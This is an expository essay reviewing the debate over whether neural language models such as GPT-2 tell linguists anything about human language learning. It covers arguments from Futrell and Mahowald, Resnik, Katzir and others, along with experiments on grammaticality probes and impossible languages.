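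Generative linguists have often explained children's success in learning language by supposing that children cannot consider most of the wrong rules. Statisticians similarly worried that flexible models can memorise their training data and then do badly on anything new. In the late 2010s, researchers found that this is true only up to a certain size. As a network grows, its errors on new data fall, then rise, then fall again once it is more than large enough to memorise all its training data.

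Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a learner can manage with a soft preference for simpler rules. Suppose a child is initially 80% confident that questions depend on phrase structure and 20% confident that they depend on word order. Short questions fit both rules, so they don't change her confidence. Now suppose her language uses word order, and each sentence that distinguishes the rules is nine times more probable under the word-order rule. Two such sentences would shift her odds from 4 to 1 for phrase structure to about 20 to 1 for word order. A child who could not consider word order would never learn that language.

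Language models can also help linguists decide which preferences to look for in human languages. Networks that predict the next word learn more easily when words that predict each other are close together, as "brown" and "box" are in "big brown box". Human languages tend to keep such words together. Linguists already knew this, but the results from networks suggest that prediction alone could produce the preference, and people also predict upcoming words.

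### Resnik's objection

The linguist Philip Resnik thinks calling language models "model systems" is an overstatement. In *Are Language Models Models?* (2026), he argues that a model must not only predict well but also have parts and relations between them that correspond to those of the thing it models. He looks for such correspondences at each of Marr's three levels.

He spends little time on the implementation level, because the designers of neural networks stopped looking to biology long ago and concentrated on performance.

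At the algorithmic level, he doubts that hard problems force different systems to converge. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Two computer programs can also produce the same Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, by different methods. One starts with the first two numbers and adds upward, reaching the twentieth number, 6,765, in 18 additions. The other repeatedly breaks each number down into the two before it, and needs 6,764 additions to get the same result.

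Resnik adds that language, unlike object recognition, consists of very distinct subproblems. Three subproblems with ten solutions each would allow 1,000 combinations, so a brain and a network could easily end up with different ones. Biologists choose laboratory animals for similarities to humans that they already know about, rather than relying on convergence. They study tumours in mice because mice share cancer-gene pathways with humans, and influenza in ferrets because ferrets have lungs similar to ours.

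He then imagines two aliens, Abbot and Costello, who read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists within a year. He sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours, and thinks people mistakenly expect language models to work like us because the models are so impressive.

At the computational level, he objects to explaining so much of language with one elegant principle, because evolution adds new abilities to old parts instead of redesigning the whole. Even if prediction did describe what people do with language, someone would still have to show how the brain's specialised parts carry it out.

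Resnik accepts language models as tools. Psychologists can use a model's surprisal to estimate how unexpected a word is to a reader, or have the model write many continuations of a sentence to represent what a listener might expect. These uses require only that the model produce plausible text, not that it process language as people do.

### The answer to the critics

Futrell and Mahowald accept that researchers must say which of Marr's levels they mean, and that convergence is only a possibility until it is tested. They think convergence is more likely than Resnik does, partly because experiments suggest that people process sound, grammar and meaning together rather than separately. They also think it would be negligent not to examine the aliens. Dolphin scientists who suddenly received a supply of sharks, they argue, would learn a lot about catching prey, even if the sharks caught it differently.

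They treat other critics more harshly. They use the name "String Statistics Strawman" for the argument that language models cannot represent language because language has a hierarchical structure and the models learn from the statistics of word strings. Their main example is *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis and colleagues, 2025), which calls the models useless for linguistics.

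Being probabilistic doesn't prevent a language model from representing hierarchy, because a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. For example, a grammar might produce "ab" with probability 0.6 and otherwise put an "a" before and a "b" after another phrase built in the same way. By nesting phrases like this, it gives "aabb" a probability of 0.24 and "aaabbb" a probability of 0.096. Learning from strings doesn't rule out hierarchy either. Children learn from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model represents hierarchy.

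The "As Good As It Gets Assumption" is that the limitations of today's models are permanent. In 1988, Pinker and Prince criticized a network that learned English past tenses, partly because it represented the sounds of words with an awkward code called Wickelphones. The criticism was correct, but it didn't apply to later networks, which didn't use Wickelphones.

In early 2023, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for more sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. It offered "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully", which is odd but meaningful. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) reports an informal experiment from late 2025 in which people rated GPT-5's sentences as no more meaningful than sentences other people had written for the same task.

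This reply is effective against critics who say that models can never do something. It does not support claims about what we can learn about people from existing models, because a future network can't supply evidence that today's networks lack.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Much of the disagreement over "model system" is about what the term means. For Resnik, it implies known correspondences between the model and what it models. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) attributes to Futrell and Mahowald the assumption that scientific models don't need a strict structural match. A shark can be a model system for dolphin scientists in Futrell and Mahowald's sense, but not in Resnik's. In his lecture, Futrell calls language models "comparative systems", which share some properties with people and lack others. Resnik could probably accept that term.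 The choice of term still matters, because someone who hears that GPT-2 is a model of human language may mistake a discovery about GPT-2 for one about people.

The disagreement over Piantadosi's use of "theory" is also partly about the word's meaning. GPT-2 is a theory if the word means anything that makes precise predictions, but not if a theory must also be something a person can understand. Choosing between these definitions would not show how people form questions.

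Whether brains and networks converge is an empirical question, and so is whether people handle grammar and meaning together or in separate steps. Neuroscientists could make progress by looking in the brain for a code similar to the plural switch. Resnik could support that experiment, and so could Futrell and Mahowald, though they would probably predict different results.

There is also a factual dispute about why the models succeed. The linguist Tom McCoy suggests that they may have acquired the formal structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible, and say it would be a striking victory for generative grammar. For now they give more credit to the usage-based tradition, whose supporters had expected statistical learning to work. That credit is fair for a prediction about machines, but we learn less from it about people, who learn words partly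 by using them to get what they want, while GPT-2 learned only from what other people had written.

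## The case that language models say little about human learners

Some linguists think we can't learn anything about people from research on language models. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) quotes Noam Chomsky's view that in principle the models "can tell us nothing about language, language acquisition, human cognition, anything". Critics have reached conclusions like this through several different arguments, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

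### A system that could fit anything

In the second century, Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with a model that put the Earth at the centre. Each planet moved around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose own centre moved around a larger circle. With enough circles, such a model can trace any path as closely as you like. Two equal circles turning in opposite directions even produce a straight line. If r is their radius and θ is the angle each has turned, their sideways movements add up and their vertical movements cancel:

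(r cos θ + r cos θ, r sin θ − r sin θ) = (2r cos θ, 0)

Circles could have fitted any other motion just as well, so their success with the planets was no evidence that planets really move that way. Futrell and Mahowald attribute a similar argument about language to several critics, including Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, and Moro and colleagues. The argument is that a neural network can approximate any pattern, so its success with English explains nothing about English.

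A network's inductive bias affects how it handles new sentences, so the argument would be decisive only if researchers just wanted to know whether a network could store English. Futrell and Mahowald think critics confuse the range of patterns a network can represent with the patterns it tends to learn. Large networks tend to learn simple functions, probably because of how training adjusts their weights. When a network trained on child-directed speech learns the first-auxiliary rule, researchers find out something about this tendency, because the network could have learned the other rule.

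Transformers can't fit every pattern. Millière cites a 2020 result by Hahn that a transformer of fixed size cannot handle some simple patterns in strings of unlimited length, such as whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Katzir, another sceptic, objects that models fit too few patterns. In April 2023 he gave GPT-4 strings such as "aabbbccddd" and "abbcdd", which have as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. The strings it produced broke both rules, and some included e's. Katzir concludes that models don't generalise as people do, but he could not have found this if they fitted every pattern equally easily.

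The reply therefore shows that the argument is not a good reason to ignore language models altogether. The comparison with Ptolemy is still a useful warning, because his model also predicted positions that nobody had yet observed, and it was wrong about how the planets moved. Similarly, a network that handles new sentences correctly has biases that suit English, but a child may succeed with different biases.

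### Knowing a language and using it

Generative linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of grammar, from performance, which is how she uses that knowledge. Memory limits, distractions and slips of the tongue affect performance. Katzir's example is "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", which means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Many people get lost in this sentence but often work it out with more time, so they must have known the grammar and struggled to apply it.

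Katzir argues that language models have no distinction between linguistic knowledge and its use, so their mistakes reveal flawed knowledge. He asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". It replied that it couldn't tell, and gave the same answer when he asked it to think a bit longer. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because newer models can work through a problem at length before they answer, which often helps.

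Some evidence also suggests that a network can have learned more than its answers show. Millière describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues on an LSTM that sometimes chose the wrong verb form. They located the part of its internal state that recorded whether the subject was singular or plural. When the network made a mistake, they adjusted that part towards the correct value, and its accuracy improved. The network could use the information correctly but had failed to retain it, which looks more like a human lapse than a failure to learn the rule. Millière also warns against the double standard of excusing people's errors as performance while counting a model's errors against its competence.

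In a 2021 argument that Millière summarises, Gabe Dupre starts from the point that text records linguistic performance. If the rules people know differ greatly from the patterns in what they say, there is no particular reason to expect a network trained to reproduce text to acquire those rules. Even if researchers worked out exactly how the network chose verb forms, they couldn't conclude that people choose them the same way. This argument doesn't depend on how models make mistakes. Dupre accepts that a network could acquire humanlike competence, though he would find it surprising. He also accepts that networks can provide indirect evidence about which of the grammars linguists propose a developing child could plausibly acquire.

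Many linguists deny that the gap between competence and performance is so large. It seemed large partly because people believed that nobody could learn a grammar just from hearing it used, and language models have weakened that belief. Linguists can't observe human competence directly either. Futrell and Mahowald point out that linguists infer it from people's judgements of sentences, which also reflect how common the words are and how plausible the meaning is. Careful experiments can separate these influences in people, and the same methods work on networks.

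This is a good answer to anyone who thinks performance can't reveal competence, but it is less effective against Dupre. A linguist can learn about English speakers' competence by testing them, but if she tests GPT-2 instead, she learns about GPT-2's competence and still needs a reason to think the two are alike.

### Probable sentences and grammatical ones

Most tests of a model's competence compare the probabilities of sentences. Katzir objects that likelihood differs from grammaticality, and that the distinction is "entirely foreign" to language models. He asked GPT-4 whether "are" or "destroys" was the better continuation of "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are", which is ungrammatical because the subject is a single duck. "Destroys" is grammatical, though a duck is unlikely to destroy anything.

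Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept the distinction but argue that probability can still be informative. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to want to convey its message and on whether the speaker makes an error in doing so. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom discuss several moons. Simplified slightly, their result is:

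log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical version) ≈ log P(message) + log P(error)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message about one moon has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a message about several moons has a probability of 1 in a million, and an error makes a sentence 100 times less probable:

| Message | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical version |
|---|---|---|
| One moon | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
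| Several moons | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |

In each row, the grammatical sentence is 100 times more probable than the ungrammatical one, because both have the same message and its probability cancels out. But the ungrammatical sentence about one moon is ten times more probable than the grammatical sentence about several moons, so no probability cut-off could separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

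Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. In the English pairs, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. When a grammatical and an ungrammatical English sentence were instead drawn at random, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75% of the time, even after correcting for features such as sentence length. The difference between the models' scores within a pair also tended to be larger where people's preference was stronger.

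Leivada and two colleagues objected in 2024 that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs two sentences to compare isn't doing the same thing. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the test-taker, and that a squirrel's intelligence shouldn't be measured with a Rubik's cube. They add that Danny Fox and Katzir, who doubt that models are useful to linguistics, have conceded that probability can sometimes provide information about grammar.

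Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They gave eight models sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and replaced the last two words with "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". Only "water cold" is ungrammatical, so it would have the highest surprisal if surprisal measured grammaticality. But endings like "cold laptops" consistently had higher surprisal than endings like "water cold", and endings like "cold tears" had about the same. The researchers compare surprisal to a diner's grimace, which could come from too much salt or too much oregano.

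Hu and colleagues' account can explain this result. "Cold laptops" changes the message to a very unlikely one, whereas "water cold" expresses the original message with an error. The experiment therefore doesn't undermine comparisons between sentences that share a message, but it does show that researchers can't tell from surprisal alone whether a sentence is ungrammatical. They must already know that the two sentences in a minimal pair differ only in grammar, so the pair tests whether a model agrees with a grammatical judgement that people have already made.

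### Looking for grammaticality inside the network

In 2026, two groups tried to avoid the problem by examining networks' internal states. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from existing text collections and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the copies using only the network's internal state at the end of each sentence. The classifier separated good sentences from bad ones better than the network's own probabilities did on standard tests of English grammar. It did worse than the probabilities on sentences that differed only in plausibility, so it wasn't just measuring probability in another way.

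The classifier also worked to some extent in languages it had not been trained on. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, it scored a random acceptable Swedish sentence higher than a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler method on 25 models. They averaged the internal states for grammatical sentences and subtracted the average for ungrammatical ones. This gives a direction, θ, and a new sentence with internal state x counts as grammatical if

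θ · x > 0

Suppose the internal state had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 0.5) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.5) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ is (2, 1). A new sentence at (0.5, −0.2) scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it counts as grammatical.

Li and Kim then checked whether θ tracked probability. They recalculated it from grammatical sentences in the least probable fifth of their collection and ungrammatical sentences in the most probable fifth. If θ had tracked probability, it should then have misclassified new sentences, but its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. In another test, θ did not separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they calculated it from the network's state just before the error, but it did when they used the state at the error.

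These results are strong evidence against Katzir's claim that the distinction is entirely foreign to language models. A network can acquire it while learning only to predict words. But in the five models where the internal signal was clearest, it classified English sentences correctly only about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and some grammatical contrasts could not be detected in any model. Li and Kim have not shown that the signal depends on the structure of the sentence. They note that the training text may have included language lessons and papers on grammar, which point out incorrect sentences. Some of these models also trained on trillions of words, so the results don't show that a child could learn the distinction the same way.

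### Why languages resemble one another

Katzir has another objection that would apply even to a model with perfect English. Unrelated languages share many patterns, and he thinks a theory of how people learn should help to explain them. One of these patterns concerns quantifiers such as "every" and "most". To find out whether most boys smoke, you only need to look at boys. Katzir invents a quantifier, "gleeb", for which "gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers. If a school has five boys and only two smokers, both of them boys, the sentence is true. If four girls then start smoking, it becomes false, although nothing about the boys has changed. No known language has such a quantifier, even though English speakers can easily express the same idea with the verb "outnumber".

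Another pattern is a restriction on questions. "With a hammer" cannot answer "How did you know the man who broke the window?", and linguists have found the equivalent restriction in every language they have checked. Katzir attributes such patterns to innate biases and sees nothing in language models that would produce them.

Piantadosi replies that simplicity, ease of learning and efficient communication might explain the pattern in quantifiers. Katzir answers that the papers Piantadosi cites don't derive it from any of these. Futrell and Mahowald offer a more general reply. The strict limits that linguists thought children needed to learn language might also have explained why languages are alike. If flexible learners can succeed without such limits, linguists need separate evidence that the limits exist. A mild preference shared by many generations of learners, such as the one for keeping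 related words close together, could also shape languages.

That preference doesn't explain why no language has "gleeb", so Katzir's objection succeeds against Piantadosi's claim that a trained network is a good theory of human language. The objection is weaker against using networks to study learning. GPT-2 learned from English, which already lacks "gleeb", so its success can't explain why languages avoid such words. If the reason lies in how people communicate, even a perfect model of one child's learning wouldn't explain it. A better test would train networks on artificial languages with and without such a quantifier, much as researchers have done with impossible word orders.

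### Strings and thoughts

*Large language models are not about natural language* raises a more basic objection, that the models don't learn language at all. Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong follow Chomsky in regarding language as a system inside the mind that builds nested structures of thought. These structures determine meaning, but people can express only some of them in words, and a written sentence doesn't show the structure behind it. For example, "old men and women" can describe old people of both sexes, or old men together with women of any age, depending on whether "old" combines with "men and women" or only with "men".

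Futrell and Mahowald reply that learning from strings doesn't rule out hierarchy, and Millière describes an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues that supports them. The researchers took BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words, and altered its internal record of whether a word was inside a relative clause. BERT's choice of verb changed as English grammar would require, so it was using something like clause boundaries. This is good evidence that such models do more than analyse strings, but it doesn't show that they build anything like thoughts, because a clause boundary can help to predict a verb without contributing to meaning.

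Futrell and Mahowald also argue that if the structures described by formal theories of meaning are central to knowing a language, researchers should be able to find them in any system that knows one. But a network might use language well without them, just as sharks find prey without echolocation. If only a system that builds human thoughts counts as language, then no success with text could ever show that a network had learned it, and the dispute is largely about what to call language.

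Bolhuis and colleagues also make claims that evidence could settle. They say children pass through stages in which they use structures absent from adult speech, while language models do not. If this is right, it matters more to research on learning than any definition of language does. Their comparison of energy use matters less, because even a large difference in hardware doesn't show whether brains and language models follow different rules. They cite a data centre that needs 70 megawatts to run 100,000 processors, against about 20 watts for a brain. At those rates, the data centre uses as much energy in 45 seconds as a brain uses in five years.

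### What the arguments would do to s

The Copernican inference depends on s, the probability that people and a network share the relevant mechanism. If the epicycle argument is right, a network's success at learning English should not change s, because the network would have learned English whether or not it worked like a person. Someone with other reasons for a high s could therefore keep it. According to Dupre's argument, good performance can raise s by only a limited amount, which shrinks as the gap between competence and performance grows.

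Katzir's arguments would lower s, because they identify particular differences. Suppose a researcher sets s at 0.5 for whatever makes people avoid words like "gleeb". She thinks a network that shared this mechanism would have a 90% chance of finding "gleeb" harder to learn than "most", and that any other network would have a 30% chance. If her network learned both words equally easily, s would fall to

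(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

Katzir doesn't report such an experiment, and a low s for quantifiers would not by itself imply a low s for critical period effects.

Bolhuis and colleagues would presumably reject the question, because if networks don't learn language, they don't belong to the class of language learners, and the Copernican argument fails at its first step. But the mechanism behind critical period effects may not be specific to language. In Ellis and Lambon Ralph's explanation, connections become harder to change as a learner gets better at a task. That could happen both in a child who builds thoughts and in a network that predicts strings, so someone could agree with Bolhuis and colleagues about grammar and still think that children and networks share this mechanism.

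## Whether language models find impossible languages hard

English speakers put the "-s" of "cleans" at the end of the verb. No known language puts such an ending four words after the verb, and many linguists think no child could acquire that rule naturally. They call a language with such rules impossible. Chemla and Nefdt mention a milder view, that people have strong biases against these languages.

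Chomsky and other critics say that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. If so, models and people generalise differently, which is a reason to set s low for grammar. If models struggle with the languages that people can't acquire, the two may share a bias. Nobody designed transformers specifically for grammar, so that bias might not be specific to language. But a language can also be hard for almost any learner because it is random or complicated.

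### What people can learn

Nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, point out that the other sources of evidence are limited too. Migration and contact between peoples have influenced which languages exist, and people who learn invented languages in a laboratory already speak a real one.

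*Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) describes two experiments on people. In 1993, Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man exceptionally gifted at languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. Everyone learned its natural rules. Only the ordinary adults eventually learned to express negation by reversing the order of the subject and verb, and nobody mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence.

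In 2003, Musso and colleagues taught German speakers versions of Italian and Japanese with some invented rules, such as putting the word for "not" after the third word. The learners learned the invented rules as well as the real ones, though they responded faster when using the real ones. Learning the real rules was associated with more activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, while better performance on the invented rules was associated with less. Futrell and Mahowald note that people learned the impossible Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

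Adults can therefore learn some impossible rules, perhaps by treating them as puzzles. The claim that children couldn't acquire such rules as part of a first language rests mainly on the rules' absence from the world's languages. Leivada and colleagues say linguists still lack a solid theory of which languages are impossible.

### Counting to 23

Mitchell and Bowers trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. In each altered version, they inserted a marker at a random point in the sentence and then did one of three things:

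- Reversal: they reversed the remaining words, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" could become "The man whose dog [marker] apples likes barks".
- Repetition: they repeated a random word 23 times before continuing the sentence.
- Substitution: they replaced each remaining word with a different one, using the same code throughout.

They then tested whether the networks chose the right singular or plural verb. The networks were right 79.3% of the time in both ordinary English and English with reversal, 75.6% with substitution and 73.2% with repetition. None of these differences was statistically significant. The repetition test was especially strange, because the repeated word was the wrong form of the verb. After "The dog", the network had to read 23 copies of "bark" and then predict "barks".

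Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the networks had no bias towards the kinds of grammar found in human languages. But they trained only a few networks on each version, and the average for repetition had a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so they could have missed a modest difference. They also tested only subject-verb agreement, which a network might learn well even if the rest of the language was hard for it to learn.

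### English rearranged

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested GPT-2 on a wider range of altered English. Here is what three of their schemes do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", if we treat every word as one token:

| Scheme | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Local shuffle | In every group of three words, move the last to the front | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
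| Partial reversal | Insert a marker, R, at a random point and reverse what follows | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very |
| Word hop | Remove the verb's ending and put a marker for it, S, four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

Other schemes reversed the whole sentence, shuffled it at random, or shuffled it in an order that depended on its length. Each altered version had a matching control, which for word hop was "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

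GPT-2 learned all the altered versions less efficiently than the controls. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by length-dependent shuffles and then local shuffles, which were easier when the groups were smaller. Reversed English was much closer to its control, and the differences for the counting rules were very small.

The researchers therefore looked at the counting rules more closely. GPT-2 predicted the S marker best when it came right after the verb, less well when four tokens later, and worst when four words later. They also ran each network on a sentence with a singular subject and replaced parts of its internal state with those from a sentence with a plural subject. This showed where the network kept the information it needed to choose the marker. All the networks developed similar solutions, but the control network developed its solution sooner.

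The word-hop experiment doesn't isolate counting, however. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the control put the marker next to the verb, so GPT-2 may have struggled with the distance. People cope well with distance when it depends on phrase structure, as in "Will the dog in the corner bark?" Hunter suggests comparing two rules that both move the marker:

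- Four words after the verb: "He clean it with a big S red broom"
- At the end of the verb's object: "He clean it S with a big red broom"

If GPT-2 shares the bias that linguists attribute to people, it should learn the object rule more easily, even when the object is long.

### Beyond English

*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested shuffles and full reversal in 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. In 11 of the languages, GPT-2 predicted the real language better than every altered version throughout training. In Italian, it did slightly better on a version that swapped each pair of neighbouring tokens, though the difference wasn't significant.

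The scores did not generally separate real languages from impossible ones. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 than English shuffled in groups of three. That may partly reflect how the text was divided into tokens. Languages with more tokens per word tended to be harder, but the correlation wasn't significant with only 11 languages.

### Unusual but possible languages

Languages that put the verb before its object usually have prepositions ("in the house"), while languages that put the verb last usually have postpositions ("the house in"). A language that breaks this pattern is implausible but not impossible. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) broke five such patterns in English and Japanese, one at a time. They used 100 million words of each version to train GPT-2 and a model that fills in hidden words.

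By the end of training, the networks predicted the altered text significantly worse than the real text in only one of the ten cases. Over the whole of training, all five altered versions of English were harder than real English, but no altered version of Japanese was harder than real Japanese. The researchers also tested whether the networks preferred the correct order for the rearranged words, and networks trained on the real languages did better in all ten cases.

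The program that rearranged the sentences made mistakes, which could have made the altered text harder to learn. For one of the English patterns, only 59% of the swaps exactly matched a linguist's, though most of the errors were minor. Xu and colleagues concede that these errors might explain some or all of their results. The similar final scores suggest that the errors didn't make the altered text much less predictable.

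Xu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the critical-period paper, draw conclusions about people in a similar way. They reason that if transformers prefer common word orders without any bias specific to language, people's preference may also come from general learning biases. If the transformers had shown no preference, the researchers would have thought it more likely that people have an idiosyncratic mechanism, possibly specific to language. This inference is better supported than the one about critical periods, because people have shown a similar preference when learning small invented languages. The transformers can therefore show that such a preference doesn't require a bias specific to language, even if they learn differently from people.

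Yang and colleagues also tested unusual orders of determiners, numbers, adjectives and nouns. GPT-2 predicted the reordered text at least as well as the real languages, even for the two orders that no known language uses. They suggest this was because the reordered text always followed one order, whereas real English has exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". In a test with minimal pairs, networks trained on those two orders chose the order they were trained on less reliably than networks trained on the real languages did.

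### Twenty-eight out of fifty-four

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, think implausible languages are a poor test of innate grammar, because communication or general learning biases could also make a word order rare. They applied six impossible schemes to nine languages and trained GPT-2 on about 90 million tokens of each version. The real language was easier in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, which is close to chance. In seven of the nine languages, the real language was no easier for GPT-2 than a version with the first and third tokens swapped.

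This result counts strongly against a general preference for real languages, but it does not rule out a bias against particular schemes. When the researchers swapped neighbouring tokens throughout the sentence, the real language was easier in eight of the nine cases. If each case were a coin toss, the real language would be easier in at least eight about 2% of the time. But with six schemes, the chance of at least one such result is about 11%.

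Ziv and colleagues also split text into tokens differently from earlier researchers and left out the usual gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. They admit that such choices could change which language the models learn better, but argue that a reliable test shouldn't depend on them.

### Hard for GPT-2, or hard for anyone?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the hardest languages in these experiments tell us little about human biases, because random shuffles have no word order to learn. If the words of a six-word sentence could come in any order, even someone who knew all six words would face 720 possible orders. This can add log₂(720) ≈ 9.5 bits of surprisal that no learner could avoid.

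A shuffle that depends on length doesn't add this uncertainty, because each English sentence has only one shuffled version. But the network has to learn a separate arbitrary order for every length, and it isn't given the sentence's length in advance. Bowers and Mitchell say that any theory would predict difficulty with such a shuffle. They give more weight to the impossible languages that networks learned almost as well as English, and think these show that the networks lack human biases.

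Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible version of English Kallini and colleagues tested was harder to learn than English itself. They also say that a network can have useful biases without being limited to learning human languages, and that the German speakers who learned impossible Italian weren't limited to human languages either.

Both sides describe the results fairly, but the differences vary greatly in size. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, report GPT-2's perplexity (lower is better):

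| Scheme | Control | Altered English |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 23.2 | 42.7 |
| Shuffle that depends on length | 23.2 | 36.8 |
| Word hop | 24.3 | 32.1 |
| Partial reversal | 21.0 | 23.1 |
| Full reversal | 21.0 | 21.2 |

The two shuffles in the table mainly show that GPT-2 has trouble with randomness and complexity. Reversals and counting rules are better tests of a bias shared with people, because they are simple to state but absent from known languages. GPT-2 had little trouble with reversal. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that reversal had a larger effect on GPT-2 and almost none on LSTMs, but they ran each condition only once. Word hop was clearly harder here, but the cause could be the distance rather than the counting.

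How far GPT-2's success with reversal should lower s depends on whether people really can't acquire such languages. Suppose a researcher's network learns partially reversed English as easily as real English, and she uses the same probabilities as for "gleeb": a 10% chance of this if the network shares human biases, and 70% if it doesn't. If she is certain that children can't acquire the language, s again falls from 0.5 to 0.125. If she gives children a 40% chance of being able to, and would then expect a network like them to succeed 70% of the time, the overall chance for such a network is

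0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34

Her s then falls only to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.7) ≈ 0.33. Bowers and Mitchell's objection therefore has some merit, but "falsify" is too strong when there is so little evidence about people.

### Keeping useful words close

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 and people share a bias towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. This fits the results well. Reversing a whole sentence keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, but shuffling separates neighbours, and shuffling in larger groups can move them further apart.

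Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, measured how uncertain the next symbol is given only the few symbols before it. Transformers and LSTMs had more difficulty with languages in which this uncertainty was higher.

In ordinary text, most useful clues are nearby, so a network gets more practice with short distances. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, removed this imbalance by building languages in which the nearest k symbols are no help at all:

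I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for every n up to k

W is a symbol, Cₙ is the n symbols before it, and I is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Roughly, for k = 1, they interleaved two unrelated sequences, such as ABC and XYZ, to make AXBYCZ. The symbol that helps predict each one is then two places back. In the control language, the sequences followed one another, as in ABCXYZ.

GPT-2 eventually learned every language almost perfectly, even at k = 8. The interleaved languages took longer, and the delay generally grew with k, so distance slowed learning.

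People may prefer nearby clues because their memory for earlier words fades, but GPT-2 can use every earlier word in its context at once. McInnerney and colleagues suspect GPT-2 prefers nearby clues because it predicts words in order, which people also do. A model that fills in hidden symbols learned the interleaved languages as easily as the controls, but it also differed from GPT-2 in other ways. Kallini and Potts suggest limiting a network's memory to see whether its preferences become more like people's.

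Even a shared preference for locality wouldn't show that networks share the bias against counting. In Hunter's test, the end of the object can be more than four words from the verb. If people still find the object rule easier in such cases, locality can't be the reason.

### Larger models

Jia and colleagues also trained models with up to 14 billion weights on the altered English. Word hop raised the largest model's perplexity by only 1.2%, compared with 33% for GPT-2. But the larger models had already learned ordinary language from a great deal of text, so they may have needed to learn only how the altered English differed from it. They were more like the German adults learning impossible Italian than children learning a first language.

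Within one family of models, as size grew from half a billion to 14 billion weights, the increase fell from 22% to 17% for shuffles that depended on length but rose from 34% to 39% for random shuffles. Larger models are better at using word order, so removing it hurts their performance more.

### Word orders the networks never saw

In "those two fluffy dogs", "fluffy" describes the dogs, "two" counts the fluffy dogs, and "those" picks out the group. The words closest to the noun combine with it first in meaning. According to *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026), people tend to follow this pattern even in an invented language where they have encountered only phrases like "those dogs" and "fluffy dogs".

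They gave networks a similar test. In 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, they found noun phrases with more than one kind of modifier (demonstratives such as "those", numbers and adjectives) and replaced each with versions that had only one. After training networks on the edited text, they compared the probabilities the networks assigned to phrases such as "two fluffy dogs" and "fluffy two dogs".

The smallest networks preferred the human order in 76% of 150 pairs and the largest in 70%, where guessing would give 50%. This ablation also succeeded, since the networks didn't need direct examples of the order. But they may still have had close substitutes, because the filter did not target "the". Phrases like "the two dogs" probably remained, and the networks could have learned from them where "those" goes.

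The researchers also tested the idea that the human preference comes from putting the words most strongly associated with a noun closest to it. In the training text, adjectives had the strongest associations with nouns and demonstratives the weakest, as this idea requires. But the strength of these associations did not predict the networks' preferences.

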